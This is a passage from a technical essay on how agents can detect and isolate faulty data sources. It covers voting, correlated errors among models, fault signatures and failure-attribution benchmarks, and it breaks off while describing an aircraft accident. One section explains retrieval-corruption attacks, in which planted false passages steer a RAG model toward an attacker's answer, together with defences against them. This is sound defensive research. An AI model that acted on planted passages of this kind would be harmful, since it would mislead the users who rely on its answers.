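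The checks can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and could never have raised an alarm. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check works. For the warehouse, a developer could feed the program a count of −5, an old timestamp and the wrong product code, and see whether it stops all three.

### Errors that leave no trace in the run

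Dubey concludes that detecting a wrong but well-formed number requires a reference outside the run's own records. In the warehouse example, suppose the shelf holds 240 crates on one day and 420 on another, but the API returns the same response of 240 both times and nothing else in the run differs. A check that reads only the run has the same input on both days, so it must give the same verdict, which is either a false alarm on the first day or a missed error on the second.

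More rules or a larger model cannot remove this limit, because nothing in the record distinguishes the two days. A program can still catch the error automatically if it has access to an independent reference, such as the ledger.

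## Asking several sources and voting

An agent that compares the API's 240 crates with the ledger's 420 can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. The scale indicates 418, which is close to the ledger's count, so the API is probably wrong. Fault-tolerant computers similarly run several copies of a component and use the output that most of them produce. Voting helps less when the sources make the same mistakes at the same time, which they often do.

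### What a majority gains

Suppose the agent asks three sources whether the warehouse can fill an order for 300 crates. Each source gives the wrong answer with probability p, and the errors are independent, which means that an error in one source makes an error in another no more likely. Because the question has only two possible answers, any two wrong sources agree with each other. The majority is wrong if exactly two sources are wrong or if all three are:

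E = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.1, this is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. So if three sources each err 10% of the time, their majority errs 2.8% of the time.

The agent can get the same result with fewer calls by asking the third source only when the first two disagree, because the third cannot change the outcome if they agree. The first two disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so the agent needs 2.18 calls on average instead of three.

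Voting helps only if the sources are right more often than wrong. If three independent sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

### Causes that several sources share

A common-cause fault is a single cause that makes several sources wrong at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the warehouse, entering a delivery twice could make both the API and ledger figures too high.

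Suppose a fifth of the errors have a cause that affects all three sources. This cause strikes in c = 2% of cases. In the remaining cases, each source errs independently with probability q = 8%, so its total error rate is still almost 10%. The majority's error rate becomes

E = c + (1 − c)[3q²(1 − q) + q³] = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.018 ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8%. The next table extends both calculations to more sources.

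| Number of sources | Majority error, all errors independent | Majority error, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% |

The shared cause keeps the error rate at 2% or higher, however many sources the agent asks. A developer who assumed that the sources fail independently would underestimate the error rate of a seven-source vote by a factor of almost eight. Beyond three or five sources, looking for the shared cause makes more sense than adding another source.

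### Voting on numbers

A strict majority vote fails on the warehouse's three estimates because 240, 420 and 418 are all different. The average is 359 crates, which isn't close to any of them. The median, the middle value, is 418. If the API returned 4,200 instead of 240, the average would jump to 1,679, while the median would only move to 420. As long as most of the sources are correct, the median always falls within the range of the correct values.

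The median ignores how precise each source is. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f ranges contain the true value, so Marzullo's method finds every point that lies in at least n − f ranges and returns the shortest interval that covers all these points.

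For the warehouse, we can use three standard deviations on either side of the API and scale counts, and allow the ledger six crates for unrecorded breakage:

| Source | Range (crates) |
|---|---|
| API | 231 to 249 |
| Scale | 406 to 430 |
| Ledger | 414 to 426 |

With n = 3 and f = 1, a point must lie in at least two ranges, so the result is 414 to 426. The method also identifies the faulty source. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) explains that a correct sensor's range must overlap those of at least n − f − 1 other correct sensors. The API's range overlaps no other, so if at most one source is faulty, the API must be the faulty one.

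In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a proof checker to show that the interval contains the correct value if at most f sources are wrong. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case where two of the three sources are wrong.

A small change in one reading can also change Marzullo's result a lot. Suppose the ledger gives 400 to 410 crates, the scale 406 to 430 and the API 430 to 440. The scale's range overlaps the ledger's from 406 to 410 and touches the API's at 430, so the result is 406 to 430. If the API's range moves up by one crate, it no longer touches the scale's, and the result shrinks to 406 to 410. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose result changes only slightly when the readings change slightly.

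### Weighting sources by their record

Sources with different error rates should not have equal votes. Suppose one source errs 5% of the time and two others err 30% of the time, all independently. A simple majority is wrong in 11.1% of cases, more than twice as often as the best source alone. For a question with two answers, probability theory gives each source the weight

w = ln[(1 − p) / p]

where p is the source's error rate. The weights here are 2.94 for the best source and 0.85 for each of the others. The two weaker sources together have a weight of 1.70, so the agent should follow the best source even when both contradict it.

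Language models can differ just as widely in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 57.7%. A simple majority vote would give these two models equal weight.

But a good record can also mislead, because it describes how a source behaved before a fault. Suppose the API has erred in 1% of past checks, and the ledger and scale in 10% each. The API's weight is 4.60, against 4.39 for the other two together. An agent that applies the formula accepts the API's claim that the warehouse cannot fill the order, although the API's database has stopped receiving updates.

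The formula goes wrong here partly because it leaves out the actual counts. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong sources always agree, but two independently wrong counts would rarely both come out near 420. If that happened once in 50 times, the odds would be about 41 to 1 in favour of the ledger and the scale. An agent should therefore compare the counts before turning them into a yes or no. Close agreement between numbers is strong evidence unless the sources got them from the same place.

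### How many sources are enough

An agent with two sources can notice that one is wrong, but it needs other evidence, such as the pattern of several residuals, to tell which. With three sources, two correct ones can outvote one faulty one. In general, f faulty sources may all give the same wrong answer, so the agent needs at least f + 1 correct sources to outvote them, or 2f + 1 in total. If more than f are faulty, the wrong answer can win, as has happened in aircraft where two faulty sensors outvoted a good one.

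This count assumes that one trusted program reads every source directly and takes the vote. The problem is harder if several agents must reach the same decision by exchanging messages, because a faulty agent can tell each of the others something different. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe this as a commander who sends an order to lieutenants by messenger. Any of them may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

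- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

Three participants cannot meet both conditions if one is a traitor. The table shows what Lieutenant 1 hears in two situations.

| Traitor | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "My order was to retreat" |
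| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "My order was to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations, so he must act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which breaks the first condition.

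Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same three versions and make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

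| Task | Participants needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that some source is wrong | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Outvote the faulty sources with a trusted voter | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Agree by exchanging unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants, because Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but it doesn't make the content true. If the API signs a false count of 240, several agents can still agree on it.

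For most agents that query a few tools, the program that runs them acts as a trusted voter, so 2f + 1 is the relevant number. The higher number matters for groups of agents without a central program. Even a participant that isn't malicious can cause the problem. For example, an agent that reads a changing database twice may honestly report 240 crates to one agent and 420 to another.

### Whether separate programs fail separately

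All these counts hold only if a limited number of sources are wrong at once, so they are of little use if one mistake spreads to most of the sources. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

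Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if they had failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Many of these failures came from similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers did not prevent such mistakes.

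Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. Their experiment does not show that voting is useless. After supporters of the method criticised the study, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were independent.

Testing can disprove independence much more easily than it can establish it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million runs on average. A tester would need several hundred million runs to check this.

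Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. These programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

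This excess, a factor of 3.7, is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but it isn't evidence that AI agents are more independent. One program failed 10,469 times, and by our calculation its failures account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each language, the excess ranged from 17.5 to 155 times. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many agents used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

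Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but some groups kept the mistakes that their members shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The researchers express the benefit of voting as a fraction:

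effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. After the researchers removed programs that failed a few basic tests, voting raised the share of problems solved, on average, from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

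When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Changing the prompt or programming language made much less difference than changing the model. A developer who wants a second opinion on code is therefore likely to get more help from asking another model than from rewording the request to the same one.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

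Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

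How often models' wrong answers match affects a vote even if the models err independently. Suppose three such models each err 10% of the time. Exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote in 0.9% of cases. In the other 1.8%, no answer has a majority, which alerts the agent to a problem. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins in 1.6% of cases, and the agent gets that warning in only 1.1%.

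Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. But the link with accuracy suggests that better models may agree on wrong answers more often.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong according to the answer key. On one of them, all 37 models chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 did. On closer inspection, at least some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. Such flaws can make models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. For the same reason, a developer should not assume that a single reference answer is right when many models contradict it.

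### Copies and repeated calls

Web pages often repeat one another. Suppose the agent needs the weight of a full crate to interpret the scale, and five online shops all list it as 20 kg. If they all copied the manufacturer's data sheet, the agent has only one source, and any error in the sheet appears on all five pages. The agent should therefore trace each figure to its origin before counting votes. Identical wording or the same unusual mistake suggests copying.

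Internal tools can also seem independent when they share a source. A dashboard, a nightly report and the inventory API may all read the same database. Similarly, agreement among three agents that read the same false report doesn't make the report more reliable. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that use retrieved documents, warns that agents with the same corrupted context can amplify a false claim.

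Calling the same faulty tool again does not provide an independent source. If the API's database has stopped receiving updates, three calls all return 240, and the vote is unanimous. Repeating a call helps only with the part of an error that changes from call to call, such as a transient fault. In their search test, Yang and colleagues wrote one fixed false answer per question into the results of every search. Agents often made more calls when tool outputs were corrupted, but more searches could only return the same false answer.

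### Answering from each document separately

Voting can also limit the damage from deliberately falsified documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages related to a question and gives them to a language model. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can influence the whole answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method in which the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages. The method then combines the answers. A false passage can change only the answer from its own group.

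For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, one of which is false, and six of the genuine passages lead to answer A and three to answer B. The false passage can add only one vote to B, so A wins by at least six to four whatever the false passage contains. In general, an answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of false passages.

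Free text needs another way to combine answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG offers two:

- The keyword method extracts the important words from each answer and counts each word at most once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the frequent words alone, without the passages.
- The decoding method builds one answer word by word. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word (or piece of a word) given each passage. No passage can add more than 1 to any word's total, so its influence has a limit.

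Xiang and colleagues measured ordinary and certified accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is measured when all passages are genuine. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the method is guaranteed to answer correctly when one passage in ten is false, whatever that passage contains. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small model, on 50 biographies and 100 questions about recent news. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

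| Task and method | Standard retrieval, genuine passages | RobustRAG, genuine passages | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| News questions, decoding | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| Biographies, keywords | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Biographies, decoding set for robustness | 78.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

The guarantee lowered scores little or not at all on short answers but by about 14 or 15 points on biographies, where details may appear in only one passage. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as standard retrieval.

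The certified figures are worst cases, and RobustRAG did better against the attacks that the researchers tried. When one retrieved passage was false, standard retrieval answered 16% of the news questions correctly and gave the planted answer to 80%. The keyword method answered 72% correctly and gave the planted answer to 15%. The certified share describes a set of test questions, because calculating it requires the genuine passages and the correct answers. A deployed agent has neither, so it cannot calculate whether the guarantee covers the question it is answering.

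Larger groups let the model read more passages together but weaken the protection. With groups of three, the decoding method no longer lost any accuracy on the news questions, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one false passage can corrupt a quarter of the vote. The guarantee disappears when half the passages are false. Separating passages also makes it hard to answer a question that requires facts from several documents. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying the method to each.

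Later methods also rely on a majority, but they choose the passages before the model writes its answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks which documents contradict each other and keeps the largest set without a contradiction. If several sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank, because an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of passages. It represents each combination as a point, with similar texts close together, and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The model then answers using the combination at the centre of that ball. This requires the model to generate only one answer, whereas RobustRAG requires one for each group of passages.

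The method requires combinations without a false passage to be in the majority. With K passages, ε of them false, and combinations of n passages, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. For pairs from ten passages, two false passages leave 28 clean pairs out of 45, which is enough, but three leave only 21. In a test with 20% false passages, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the planted answer in 1% of cases. Its guarantee is of a different kind from RobustRAG's. It limits how far false passages can move the chosen point, but does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

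*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes a separate model's internal activations as that model processes the question. It subtracts the changes that come from the shared topic, then removes documents that lie far from the majority. The paper reports low attack success rates even against attackers who know the whole method.

All these methods depend on most of the relevant documents being right. If eight of ten pages repeat the same outdated figure and two give the current one, a filter of this kind is likely to remove the two current pages as outliers.

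## Working out which source is wrong

An alarm on a residual shows that two values disagree, but not which of them is wrong. To isolate the faulty source, an agent can look at the pattern of several residuals, or make further calls whose results depend on where the fault lies. In experiments, language models often fail to isolate the source, especially when the wrong value is plausible.

### The pattern of alarms

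The three stock estimates give three residuals, each comparing two sources. A fault in one source changes the two residuals that use that source and leaves the third near zero.

| Faulty source | API − ledger | API − scale | Scale − ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Scale | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Ledger | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Engineers call each of these patterns the signature of a fault. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes isolation as recognising which signature matches the observed alarms. When the API returns 240 crates, the first two residuals trigger alarms and the third does not, so the API is at fault.

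Suppose the API returns 410 crates, while the ledger still shows 420 and the scale 418. The thresholds stay the same, because they follow from the normal scatter of each pair.

| Comparison | Residual | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| API − ledger | −10 | 9 | Yes |
| API − scale | −8 | 15 | No |
| Scale − ledger | −2 | 12 | No |

Every signature has two alarms, so a single alarm matches none of them. The agent has detected a probable fault but cannot isolate it.

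If one source is wrong, the other two should agree, so the sizes of the residuals suggest which one it is. The ledger and the scale differ by only half a standard deviation, which makes the API the most likely to be wrong. The API and the ledger differ by 3.3 standard deviations, which makes the scale the least likely. The ledger could well be wrong instead, because the API and the scale differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and two correct sources differ by at least that much about one time in nine.

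Small faults are harder to isolate than to detect. One sensitive residual is enough to raise an alarm, but matching a fault to its signature requires every residual in that signature to respond. The next table shows this for an API that reads too low, assuming normally distributed errors.

| API shortfall (crates) | API − ledger triggers an alarm | Alarms match the API's signature |
|---|---|---|
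| 10 | 63% | 15% |
| 15 | 98% | 50% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 84% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that sees an incomplete pattern should gather more evidence before it blames the source with the nearest signature.

### Faults that look alike

A complete signature can also point to the wrong source. Suppose a clerk enters the delivery of 120 crates twice, so both the API and the ledger show 540. The scale still shows 418, which differs from both, so the alarms match a scale fault even though only the scale is right. The same signature appears when damp crates weigh more than the agent assumes, and replacing the scale would not fix that.

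Additional residuals can separate faults that look alike. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) gives the signatures of 11 faults in a turbocharged petrol engine. With the original seven residuals, three pairs of faults share a signature and one fault triggers no alarm. Five more residuals separate two of the pairs and detect the missed fault, but the third pair still shares a signature across all 12.

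Simultaneous faults require a stricter design. If all three warehouse residuals trigger alarms, at least two sources are probably wrong, but the pattern doesn't show which ones. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) uses the term strong isolability for the ability to isolate any number of simultaneous faults. The simplest way to achieve this is to make each residual respond to only one fault. In the warehouse, the agent could do this by comparing each source separately with a careful hand count.

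### How satellite navigation isolates a fault

Satellite navigation receivers have to solve the same problem within seconds. A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, and a faulty satellite can make that position far off without any error message. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* that ground stations can take up to two hours to detect and correct an erroneous transmission, so aircraft receivers check the signals themselves.

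A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to find its position, because it has to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. Any four distances yield a position that fits them, even if one distance is wrong. A fifth satellite provides a check, because the five distances fit a single position only if they are all correct. But five satellites are not enough to identify the faulty one, because the remaining four distances fit a position whichever satellite the receiver leaves out.

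With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn, and the remaining five agree only when the faulty one is left out. Six is two more than the receiver's four unknowns, which are its three position coordinates and its clock error. The warehouse has one unknown, the number of crates, so three sources are enough.

These are minimum numbers, because some arrangements of satellites make a fault hard to detect. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) includes an analysis of aircraft approaching an airport when 21 satellites are operating. Detection was available 98.1% of the time, but identification of the faulty satellite was available only 83.4% of the time. Adding a barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, raised these figures to 99.5% and 94.4%.

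An altimeter can replace one satellite in either check. The FAA warns pilots not to calibrate the altimeter with GPS altitude, whose large errors would invalidate the check. An agent makes a similar mistake if it tests the API against a report that takes its figures from the API.

### Tests an agent can run

Unlike a satellite receiver, which has to work with the signals it gets, an agent can choose its next call. Suppose it has the API's 240 and the ledger's 420 and has not yet read the scale. At least four things could explain the difference: the API returned one bad response, its database stopped updating, the agent entered the code of a similar product, or the API is right and the ledger is wrong.

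Four tests can help separate these explanations: repeating the call, asking a question with a known answer, varying the input and using another tool. For the question with a known answer, suppose a worker counted 75 crates of another product this morning. The table shows what each test should return.

| Test | One bad response | Database frozen | Wrong product code | Ledger wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
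| Repeat the same call | 420 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Ask for the product counted this morning | 75 | An older count | 75 | 75 |
| Search by product name instead of code | 420 | 240 | 420 | 240 |
| Read the scale | About 420 | About 420 | About 420 | About 240 |

A repeated call distinguishes a transient fault from the other three explanations, which all predict another 240.

The known-answer test exposes a frozen database only if the known count changed after the updates stopped. A product whose count has not changed for a month would pass. The agent can also request a product that does not exist. If the API returns 240 for an invented code, it is probably returning a default value.

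The search by name is the main test of whether the agent's own call was wrong. The new input has to avoid the suspected mistake, so reformatting the same wrong code would be useless. The input to the alternative tool has to avoid it too. If the agent weighs the wrong product's shelf, the scale's reading can match the API's result and seem to confirm the error.

The agent needs only two of the four tests if only one thing is wrong and the tests themselves work. It can search by name first. If that returns 420, repeating the original call shows whether the cause was one bad response or a wrong code. If it returns 240, reading the scale shows whether the database is frozen or the ledger is wrong. Such tests should only read data, because repeating a payment or an order could do damage.

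In probability terms, a test result changes the odds between two explanations A and B as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If both explanations predict the result equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Agents often choose such uninformative tests. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examines agents that look for the root cause of failures in cloud software. One of their tools collects observations that support a suspected cause. When the suspected cause was wrong, the agent still kept it after 83% of calls to this tool. Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true cause in 84% to 95% of the runs in which it named the wrong component. It also confused services affected by a fault with the service that caused it.

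Agents can also misread the effects of their own mistakes. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that test a connection on the wrong port. The connection fails, and the agent may then treat the failure as a symptom of the fault it is investigating. A test with a known answer would help here too. If the same call fails on a service known to work, the problem is probably the call.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies this idea to tests of agents. Before attributing a failed task to the agent, it checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. If the reference solution fails, the environment or the grading program may be at fault.

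*SSCBench* (2026) points out that whether an agent sees evidence against a false output depends on what it does next. An agent that never reads the scale gets no sign that 240 is wrong. A developer who studies only the final answer can't tell whether the agent never read the scale or read 418 and ignored it.

### How well models find the decisive mistake

Researchers have mostly studied isolation after a run has failed, and they call it failure attribution. A model reads the log of a failed run by a team of agents and identifies the agent responsible and the decisive step. A step is usually called decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, the best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

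Failures are easier to trace when the logs are more complete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote. With the full logs and the correct answer to the task, a diagnosing agent found the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

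Chen and colleagues also let the diagnosing agent rerun the system from a suspected step to see what would change. This is the closest measured evidence for active tests, and the gain was small. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the diagnosing agent had the correct answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it did not. The second result is more relevant to a deployed agent, which rarely has the correct answer. The experiment reran agents' steps, so it doesn't show how much a query with a known answer would help with a faulty tool.

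Another approach is to train a model to identify which source is wrong. *AgenTracer* creates training examples by injecting faults and replaying failed runs with changes. Its 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

An agent can be wrong because its source was wrong or because it misread a correct source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy, an error that replacing the program would not fix.

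The method first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines up to two of these sources per step and judges whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. It makes a final judgment from the whole log and these findings. The table compares the method's step accuracy with that of the same model reading the log directly. Neither was given the correct answer to the task.

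| Failed runs | Direct reading | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built agent team | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | 54.3% | 65.4% |

The average of 57.6% is four times the 2025 figure, but much of the difference comes from the newer model and the added test runs. Direct reading already averages 52.0%. The three lower rows come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which replays the start of a successful run and then injects a mistake. An injected mistake may stand out more than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated for single-agent runs in this benchmark, so the low scores for teams may understate how accurate attribution is for an agent that works alone.

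High scores can also come from a trivial rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right in 67% to 96% of cases on three sets of customer-service runs. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels placed the failure where they stopped. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind is right in only 12% to 16% of cases, so BLADE's scores there require reading the log.

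Some failures have no single cause, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to count as causes. If a tool returns a wrong value, one agent accepts it, and a second fails to check it, correcting any of the three steps could prevent the failure.

### Locating injected faults

Research on failure attribution mostly concerns agents' mistakes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies faults in the tools and connections around agents. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types. This gave 275 logs, from which they removed all traces of the fault injection.

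Five models read the logs without special training. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault type in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the runs where the fault had a location, and both type and component in 22%. The next table shows how often the correct type was among a model's first three guesses, out of 25 runs each.

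| Fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| A tool responds 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| A request goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| A tool's output is corrupted | 5 | 4 |
| A safety check passes a request it should block | 1 | 1 |

The models did well when the log contained an error message and badly when it did not. DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly labelled 22 of the 25 fault-free runs, so it did not report a fault in every run.

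The models read logs condensed to one line per event with a short preview of each output, which may have hidden some corrupted values. But DeepSeek-v4-pro was slightly less accurate at identifying fault types when it read the full logs, at 21.6%. These results cover only general models that read a log and could not query a tool again. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested specialised detectors.

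The researchers also gave three Qwen models the fault-free run of the same input for comparison. With it, the models' first three guesses included the correct fault type more often, by 3.9 points for the smallest model and 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. The reference run helped most with faults that change something measurable. For Qwen3-14B, recognition rose by 55 points when a tool returned an oversized output and by 35 points when a tool was slow.

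Recognition fell by 5 to 15 points for corrupted outputs. The models did not identify the corruption even with a correct output beside the false one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text of a plausible false output does not differ from that of a correct one in any consistent way that the models can interpret as corruption.

A program can more reliably find the point where two runs diverge. Mazumder and Lia's workbench does this, and in one example it identifies the second step, where a tool timed out in one run and worked in the other. This is easy in a test, where only the fault differs between runs, but harder in the warehouse, where the stock also changes from day to day.

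## Faulty physical sensors

Unlike a database, which returns stored data, a sensor converts a physical quantity, such as weight or airflow angle, into a number. Its readings vary randomly even when it works properly, and they can become inaccurate gradually. Accurate readings must also fit the physical laws that relate them to other readings. Aircraft designers have long used these properties to detect faulty sensors, and accident investigators have documented in detail how such checks can fail.

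### How sensors go wrong

If x(t) is the true value at time t, a working sensor reports

y(t) = x(t) + n(t)

where n(t) is noise, a small random error that averages out to zero. Each type of fault changes this equation differently. In the table, the warehouse shelf holds 420 crates, or 8,400 kg, and the scale's noise has a standard deviation of 80 kg (4 crates).

| Fault | Reported value | Example |
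|---|---|---|
| Bias | x(t) + b + n(t) | A beam carries part of the load, so every reading is about 600 kg too low |
| Drift | x(t) + d·t + n(t) | A spring weakens, and the readings fall by another 10 kg each day |
| Freezing | The same value at every t | The scale shows 8,360 kg whatever is on the shelf |
| Spike | x(t) + n(t), with a brief large error | A forklift bumps the shelf, and one reading jumps to 12,000 kg |

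A simple threshold catches the spike. Detecting bias usually requires comparison with another source, and detecting drift requires a test that adds up small errors, such as CUSUM. A frozen sensor can be recognized by its lack of noise. If the scale displays steps of 10 kg and its noise is independent from one reading to the next, five identical readings in a row occur by chance about once in 360,000 attempts. Checking for repeated readings would be useless for the inventory API, because a stored count should stay the same until someone changes it.

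Like CUSUM, the test needs a program that stores readings between orders. The times of the readings also matter, because if 30 crates leave between the scale's reading and the ledger's last entry, the two will differ by 30 crates even though both are correct.

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean during a check flight at the end of its lease, killing all seven people aboard. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), explains that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight and remained stuck for the rest of the flight.

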